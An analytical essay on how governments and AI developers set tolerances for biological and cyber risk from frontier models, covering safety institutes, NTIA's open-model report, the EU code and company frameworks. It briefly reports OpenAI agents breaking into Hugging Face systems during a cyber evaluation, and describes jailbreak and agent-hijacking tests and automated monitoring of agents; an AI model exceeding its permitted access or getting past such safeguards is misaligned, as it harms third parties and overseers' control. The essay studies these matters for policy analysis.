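Britain announced its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the United States announced a counterpart within NIST the same week. Neither institute was a regulator. The British government's founding paper listed four subjects for testing: dual-use abilities (including cyber and biological ones), effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control. UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so security officials were involved before the institute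 existed.

The American institute depended on companies' consent to test their models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and that other frontier companies had no such agreements. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

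In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing among agencies. The table is based on the text published by the American Presidency Project.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Biological and chemical | US AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to write a plan; Energy to start a pilot project |
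| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | The same |

Biology had the slowest timetable for classified testing. The NSA had 120 days to build a classified cyber test, while the agencies responsible for biology had 210 days to produce a plan for future tests. The plan had to include precautions to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for offensive weapons development. The United States has renounced biological weapons, and an experiment on whether a model helps someone make one can look like work on a weapon. The NSA doesn't have this problem because the United States openly runs offensive cyber operations.

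The memorandum gave the US institute 180 days to test at least two models before their release, if companies cooperated. The institute was to measure whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the developer the finding and any recommendations. The memorandum did not set a test score that would require an agency to reach that conclusion, or give the institute power to enforce its recommendations.

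All of these deadlines fell after President Biden left office. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in 2026, more than a year after the executive order ended.

In November 2024, the institute announced a taskforce to carry out the shared work, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it brought together the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop tests and assess risks in fields including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. TRAINS continued after the change of president and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

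### The case for leaving open models alone

Executive Order 14110 also asked for advice on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency whose sample decision grid was described earlier, received 332 public comments and published its advice in July 2024.

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open models at that time. It did accept that developers cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it, which seemed a strong reason for caution.

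NTIA used marginal risk because it wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater with open models than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those that people have already downloaded.

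The third condition follows from the irreversibility, since a new restriction can't recall an old model. But the condition also makes the risk added by each release look small. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of some attack is 1% with search engines alone, 1.3% with the open models already available, and 1.35% after a new release. The new release adds only 0.05 percentage points, but ten such releases would add half a percentage point. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it warned that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

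NTIA found that no model available at the time, open or closed, helped people make weapons more than information already on the internet did. Information might not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA worried more about specialised biological design tools, which could produce new information, while chatbots mostly repeat what is already available. It noted that cyberattack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and thought the largest added cyber risk in the near term might be better phishing, meaning fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Open models also helped defenders, who could analyse sensitive data without sending it to an AI company.

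NTIA compared three policies: restrict open models, monitor them and prepare to act, or accept and promote them. It chose monitoring mainly because the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. A ban would also have cut off much of the research that could produce better evidence. It might have sent investment abroad, and it would have achieved little if other countries released similar models. Some commenters thought that the US Constitution protected publishing model weights as speech.

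The drawback, as NTIA admitted, is that evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model is released. NTIA proposed watching closed models, which usually gain an ability first, and called the interval before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". This works if that interval is longer than the government needs to notice a danger, reach a decision and enforce it. If open models catch up in six months and the government needs nine, it will act three months too late. NTIA also said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

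The decision grid in the report's appendix shows how an agency might act on the evidence. For each combination of the user's training and the source of materials, it lists measures NTIA suggests the agency consider: restricting models, restricting materials, or controlling fine-tuning (further training a model on chosen data).

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
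|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
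| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells, even though the report argues against restriction. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but it suggests that the agency had a high tolerance for unproven danger and a much lower one once somebody had shown that a model enabled an amateur to make a weapon. The grid leaves out how many people would try to make the weapon and how many each attack would kill, so an agency could not calculate an expected loss from it.

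NTIA came closer than most agencies to stating how much risk it would tolerate. It said the government should consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. It would therefore accept risks that exceed benefits by some margin, though its report does not quantify "substantially". That margin may partly reflect the legal and practical difficulty of enforcing restrictions, and partly the agency's job of promoting communications and the internet.

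### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would work more closely with defence scientists. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the statement about bias unless the institute was already doing little work on it.

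In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would keep testing models for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of adversaries, check the adversaries' models for foreign influence, and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

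The statement applied the word "demonstrable" to whole fields. It did not say what would count as a demonstration, or whether a company would have to prove that its model was safe or CAISI would have to prove that it was dangerous. The word sounds like NTIA's demand for evidence, which would mean that CAISI tolerated a risk until somebody had shown it. But less than a year earlier, NTIA had found no uplift from current models in one of those fields, so the statement may only have meant that CAISI should leave more speculative dangers alone.

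In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which pushed for faster AI development but warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and weapons. It gave CAISI the lead in testing for these risks. For biology, it proposed that institutions with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This measure restricts materials, the alternative in NTIA's grid. The plan also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, consistent with NTIA's conclusion, although the new administration had revoked the order that required NTIA's report.

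### Danger or competitiveness

The plan also told CAISI to study Chinese models, and CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best cost 35% less to run. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies this American model as GPT-5 mini.

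CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In simulated tasks, testers gave agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, malicious instructions to divert them from their work. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than those using the American frontier models. Some agents sent phishing emails, and others ran malware or stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

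The hijacking results concern harm to the customer who uses the agent, while the jailbreaking results concern possible harm to third parties, which is the usual national security concern. Price and popularity matter mainly for competition, though a popular model also exposes more people to its flaws. Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". The published key findings do not include biological uplift.

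Cyber scores are the hardest to interpret because a low score counts against DeepSeek as a competitor but also means that the model offers less help to an attacker. The danger depends on both the model's ability and how often it complies with malicious requests. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in real software, the DeepSeek model with the 94% response rate solved 36.0% of tasks, and GPT-5 solved 65.6%. Multiplying each solve rate by the response rate to malicious requests gives about 34% for DeepSeek (0.94 × 36.0) and 5% for GPT-5 (0.08 × 65.6). This is only a rough illustration, because the malicious requests and the hacking tasks came from different tests and the 8% describes the American models as a group. But it shows how the weaker model could be more useful to a criminal.

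The CVE-Bench scores come from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Cybench, the other cyber test in the table, consists of puzzles from hacking competitions.

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
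| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7% | 16.7% |

CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones. That is the right comparison for judging competitiveness, but NTIA's third condition requires a comparison with open models that people could already download. Kimi raised the best CVE-Bench score among open models from 42.2% to 50.5% but did worse than the American gpt-oss on Cybench, so the added danger was modest and showed up on only one of the two tests. The longer trend is more worrying, because the best CVE-Bench score among the open models in the table nearly doubled in the ten months after DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025.

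The Kimi evaluation also covered science, mathematics and software engineering, where a high score mostly indicates a useful product. On one mathematics test Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. Another test measured agreement with Communist Party talking points, which was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

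CAISI's later evaluations paid more attention to method and to safeguards. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 with American models. V4 roughly matched frontier American models on the benchmarks its developer had chosen, but CAISI found that it lagged on others, including a cyber test. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. According to the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI's ranking combined nine widely used public benchmarks with one that CAISI had built.

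CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, covered misuse in more detail. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed help with building cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

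CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI compared it with American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. This is a fair test of which model is stronger, but it is less helpful for judging how much danger Kimi K3 adds, because a criminal can strip Kimi's safeguards but can only use the American models with theirs in place. A model that scores well below the others in such a test may therefore still be the best one available to an attacker.

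CAISI's evaluations measure both danger and competitiveness. The DeepSeek and Kimi K2 reports were mostly about competitiveness, with some security tests, while the GLM-5.2 assessment dealt more directly with misuse. None of the published findings includes a level of danger at which the government would act.

### The European alternative

The European Union addressed the same dangers through product law. Its AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in the European market and leaves national security to the member states. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold in the American order. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological,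 radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

Unlike the American documents, the code requires a developer to say in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, and to justify the method. The developer must set at least one measurable tier of risk that its model has not yet reached, allow a margin for error, and explain what it will do at each tier. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it, and may have to delay or withdraw the model.

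The European method requires each company to set and write down its own risk tolerance. The Commission's AI Office can question that tolerance, and it can eventually fine companies that break the underlying law. But the code contains no common limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, so two developers can accept different amounts of risk and both comply. A company may also skip the outside evaluators that the code normally requires if it shows that its new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Like NTIA's approach, this exemption relies on marginal risk, and it has the same weakness if the earlier model was not safe enough.

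### What the narrower focus leaves out

Critics of the security focus say it neglects harms that are already happening. When Britain renamed its institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope. A biased model can harm people without an attacker, for example by rejecting loan applicants because of their race. In the United States, Memorandum 25 had called for voluntary testing to address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. CAISI's new mandate mentioned none of these, and the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its AI risk framework.

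When the name changed, Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said it had always concentrated on security, and GCHQ's early role supports him. The complaint that the institute abandoned fraud and loss of control is weaker than the one about bias. The government named fraud as a priority when it announced the new name. Two months later the institute published RepliBench, which tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

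The American record is more mixed. Executive Order 14110 listed escape from human control as one of three dangers, but CAISI's statement did not include it among its examples. However, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI a part in a research programme on controlling and understanding AI systems, so the subject remained a research topic although it was no longer a named testing priority. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security after the order was revoked, which is broadly right, although the order had already put weapons and cyberattacks first.

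A better defence of the narrow focus is that other bodies can deal with the remaining harms. NTIA noted that several American enforcement agencies regarded AI discrimination as within their existing powers. A bank regulator can examine lending decisions without secret intelligence, but few people outside government can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would work. Dividing the work this way is reasonable as long as the other agencies do their share.

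CAISI did not strictly follow that division, though. It tested Chinese models for political slant, an issue of speech and bias that has little to do with cyberattacks or weapons.

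## How developers set their own limits for biological and cyber risk

AI developers have written more than governments about how much danger would make them act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a document listing the model capabilities that would lead the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. All three documents began as voluntary promises, and the companies have revised them several times.

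### From a threat scenario to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first sets out how the company chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible path to severe harm and measure how close a model comes to enabling it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Three fields qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

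OpenAI excluded political persuasion because it thought persuasion fell outside this definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons to a lower category for further research, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. The developers' caution about biology and cyberattacks therefore reflects both how dangerous they think these risks are and how well they can test for them.

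OpenAI then sets a threshold for each danger. In one biological scenario, a terrorist with some scientific training wants to use a known pathogen. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such a person meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Because that baseline stays fixed, a series of small improvements can add up to enough help to cross the threshold, which NTIA's third condition could miss.

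OpenAI starts with automated questions and chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can ask for slower work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The committee then judges from all the evidence rather than the score alone.

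If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the harm could occur, choose safeguards for each and measure how well they work. The committee recommends a decision, the company's leaders make it, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI does not put a number on "sufficiently". The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the passages on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because a risk tolerance needs to state both how large a harm must be to count and how likely it may remain after safeguards, and OpenAI has stated only the first.

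Anthropic relies more on written argument. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, though it concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

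Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version came out in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". For weapons and cyberattacks, Google defines these levels by the additional expected harm a model would cause at a severe scale, which is close to the formula Anterola and colleagues use. Testers also use a lower alert score to detect when a model is approaching a level. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

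The table simplifies the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 when it assesses particular models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Threshold | What the model makes possible | What the company has said it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Someone with basic training creates a known threat | Add misuse safeguards before release, and protect the model from theft |
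| OpenAI, Critical, biology | An expert creates a highly dangerous new threat, or the model does the whole job with laboratory equipment | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important flaws | As for High biology, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour |
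| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Attacks through unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or novel attacks from a general instruction, without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with basic technical training makes or obtains a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and uses it | Keep up the "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team develops a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers |

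A developer can be very cautious about a risk even if it has published no limit for it. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but in April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its cyber abilities.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. They include classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could help an amateur make a weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could do so.

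OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability reverses the burden of proof. Under this precautionary rule, it adds safeguards unless tests show that the model lacks the ability. Under the more obvious rule, it adds them once tests show that the model has the ability. Both rules lead to the same decision for very weak and very strong models. They lead to different decisions when the tests are inconclusive, which happens more often when the tests are poor. A developer that follows the precautionary rule accepts that weak evidence can be enough to restrict a model,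 although developers object when an agency does the same.

But the consequences are different. A developer that can't rule out danger usually adds safeguards and goes on selling the model, while an agency may stop people from using it altogether. Take the invented developer from the earlier table, with a benefit of $500 million and a possible harm of $10 billion. Suppose that safeguards cost $20 million and prevent half of the expected harm. They are worth buying if

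$20 million < 0.5 × p × $10 billion

which is true for any p above 0.4%. Withholding the model is worthwhile only when p is above 5%, or higher still once safeguards are an option. At p = 1%, a developer with no special dislike of risk would therefore add the safeguards and release the model. So the precautionary ratings of 2025 and 2026 do not prove that developers have a low risk tolerance. They may only show that safeguards were cheap compared with the harm.

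They are probably cheapest in biology, where few customers need the answers that a classifier blocks, and more costly in cybersecurity, where defenders do.

The precautionary rule also lets a company put off finding out whether a model has the ability. Once the company has added safeguards, it has less reason to pay for an expensive trial that might show they were unnecessary. Tests also do not always improve as fast as the models. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

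A company can also adjust its rules just before applying them. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the biological scenario involved many people getting help from an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning seems plausible, but no outside body had to agree to the change.

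### The evidence on biological uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of tasks in a real laboratory. In the group with AI models, 5.2% (four of 77) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (five of 76) in the group with only the internet.

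On its face, this result favours release. Nearly all participants failed, with or without a model, and the group with models did slightly worse. NTIA noted in 2024 that making a weapon takes laboratory skill as well as information, and the trial suggests that a chatbot does not easily supply that skill.

However, nine successes are very few to draw conclusions from. If the models had really doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would, by a rough calculation, fail to find a statistically significant difference about three times in four. The trial could still have detected a much larger effect, such as models turning amateurs into competent technicians.

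The individual tasks offer more data because many more people succeeded at them. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. After seeing the results, the researchers ran a further analysis and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62.

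Suppose an agency or a company will restrict a model if it at least doubles a novice's success at a typical task (an invented limit). If restriction requires proof that the model exceeds the limit, the study does not justify it, since the interval includes values below 2 and even below 1. The study also does not justify unrestricted release if that requires proof that the model stays under the limit, because 2.62 is above 2. Two sides can agree on every number and on how much uplift they would tolerate, but still disagree about who has to prove what.

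The uncertainty grows when several tasks must succeed in sequence, as in the earlier five-stage attack example. Over three independent steps, a factor of 1.4 per step becomes about 2.7 overall, with an interval of 0.4 to 18. Real steps are not independent, and no probability can exceed 100%, so the upper figure is far too high for most cases.

Written tests have given more alarming results. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The difference from the later trial is not surprising, because a good plan doesn't give people the practical skill to carry it out. A developer who relies on written tests will therefore tend to overestimate uplift, at least for amateurs.

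The laboratory trial may also underestimate the present danger. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026. It also tested novices, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams with scientific training. A model might greatly help a biologist who needs advice on what to try next, even if it is little use to a beginner with poor laboratory technique.

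A laboratory trial takes months, so developers need faster tests too. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of one such test, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. It has 1,010 open-ended prompts that cover the planning and operational sides of an attack as well as the science. Its designers tried to choose prompts that people could not readily answer with ordinary search tools, so that a good response would be a sign of uplift. Many older benchmarks only checked whether a model gave the right answer.

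They tried the prompts on an openly available model and worked around its refusals to get more answers to judge. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations then rated 942 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer without looking elsewhere. Each expert had roughly 200 to 400 responses to read, so each response received between three and six ratings.

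This design captures things that a multiple-choice test misses. For example, a wrong answer that a user accepts could misdirect an attack, and a correct but incomplete one may be harmless. But the experts estimated what a malicious user would do with an answer rather than observing one. The team made its comparison with search engines while selecting the prompts, so the benchmark has no control group like the one in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The team concluded that the method was viable for rapid assessment, which seems reasonable as long as nobody reads the scores as a probability of attack.

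Ackerman and colleagues did not name the model they tested because it refused so few requests that they thought publishing its results could be dangerous. This is a responsible choice, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

None of these studies covers the whole biological risk. In a podcast by the research institute RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes three dangers, which are help with acquiring weapons, help with getting around controls on materials, and the design of organisms that do not exist in nature. Guerra earlier built up the US government's capacity for such evaluations at NIST. The novice trial mainly tests laboratory skill, which is only part of the first danger. Guerra also wants several layers of defence, since an attacker may get past any one of them. If the other layers are strong, a developer can accept a higher chance that its own safeguards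 fail, but it does not control those layers and may not know how good they are.

### Why Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are consistent under the definition of CB-2 then in force.

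A model crosses the CB-2 threshold only if it can replace scarce expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best programmes. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. If the model saves the team months of work but the team still needs the specialist, the model has provided uplift but has not crossed the threshold.

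Anthropic revised this definition on 26 May, two weeks before it published the assessment, to "better track the threat model of concern". The earlier threshold, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. A model that significantly uplifts well-resourced actors would probably come close to that earlier threshold, if not cross it. The new threshold is arguably better because it depends on whether the model removes a particular obstacle. It is also harder to cross, and few people outside the company could judge how much a leading specialist still adds.

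For models that cross CB-2, Anthropic plans only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own. Its commitment therefore falls short of what it says would keep the risk low, and a government that wanted the stricter standard might restrict a model that fully complied with Anthropic's commitment.

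### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's strictest limit, the Critical level, had its first real test in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model called Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and used automated monitors to watch all of Astra's work as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

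OpenAI was already tightening its controls because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training and says that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors raise an alarm about a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

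On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In each, it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

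The published examples are narrower than the definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it released, or may have decided that two such systems were enough to expect success against others. Either way, the public could not fully check the judgement behind the rating. A company trying to avoid the Critical label could have used the same gap to argue for a lower rating.

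OpenAI concluded at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). For the older model, the figure is over 99%. The calculation explains why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone, but it is pessimistic because separate classifiers and account monitoring back up the model's refusals, and a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

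OpenAI also limited access to Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a more restricted version, and the company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. On 18 August it still planned to revise the framework, and ten days later it restarted a large training run it had held back.

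This can reasonably be defended. OpenAI put the new controls in place before it settled on the rating, and since Astra was not formally Critical in August, the duty to halt had perhaps not begun. But OpenAI itself decided when the rating became final and when the safeguards were sufficient, and it announced both in one document. Such a rule restrains the company only as far as its own staff are willing to say that the safeguards are not ready. They sometimes do say so. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

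### What happens when competitors do less

A state cares about the total danger from all the models its enemies can use, but a developer decides only about its own models, and it loses customers if it waits while others release theirs. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written this into their policies.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a field if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. If every company had to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, no two could keep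 lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But a careless company that had not accepted this condition could still lead the others to lower their safeguards towards its level.

Anthropic's position changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

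The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism would hold even if Anthropic's argument is right, since the value of a promise to stop depends largely on the company keeping it when stopping becomes difficult. The argument also assumes that rivals would continue regardless, but a leading company's release can itself persuade them to hurry.

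Anthropic retained some promises to delay. If it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them before proceeding. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 alone would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

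The policy is firmest on protections against amateur weapon-makers. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve these ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. This supports the view that developers, too, are most cautious about biology, though these safeguards are also the least burdensome for them.

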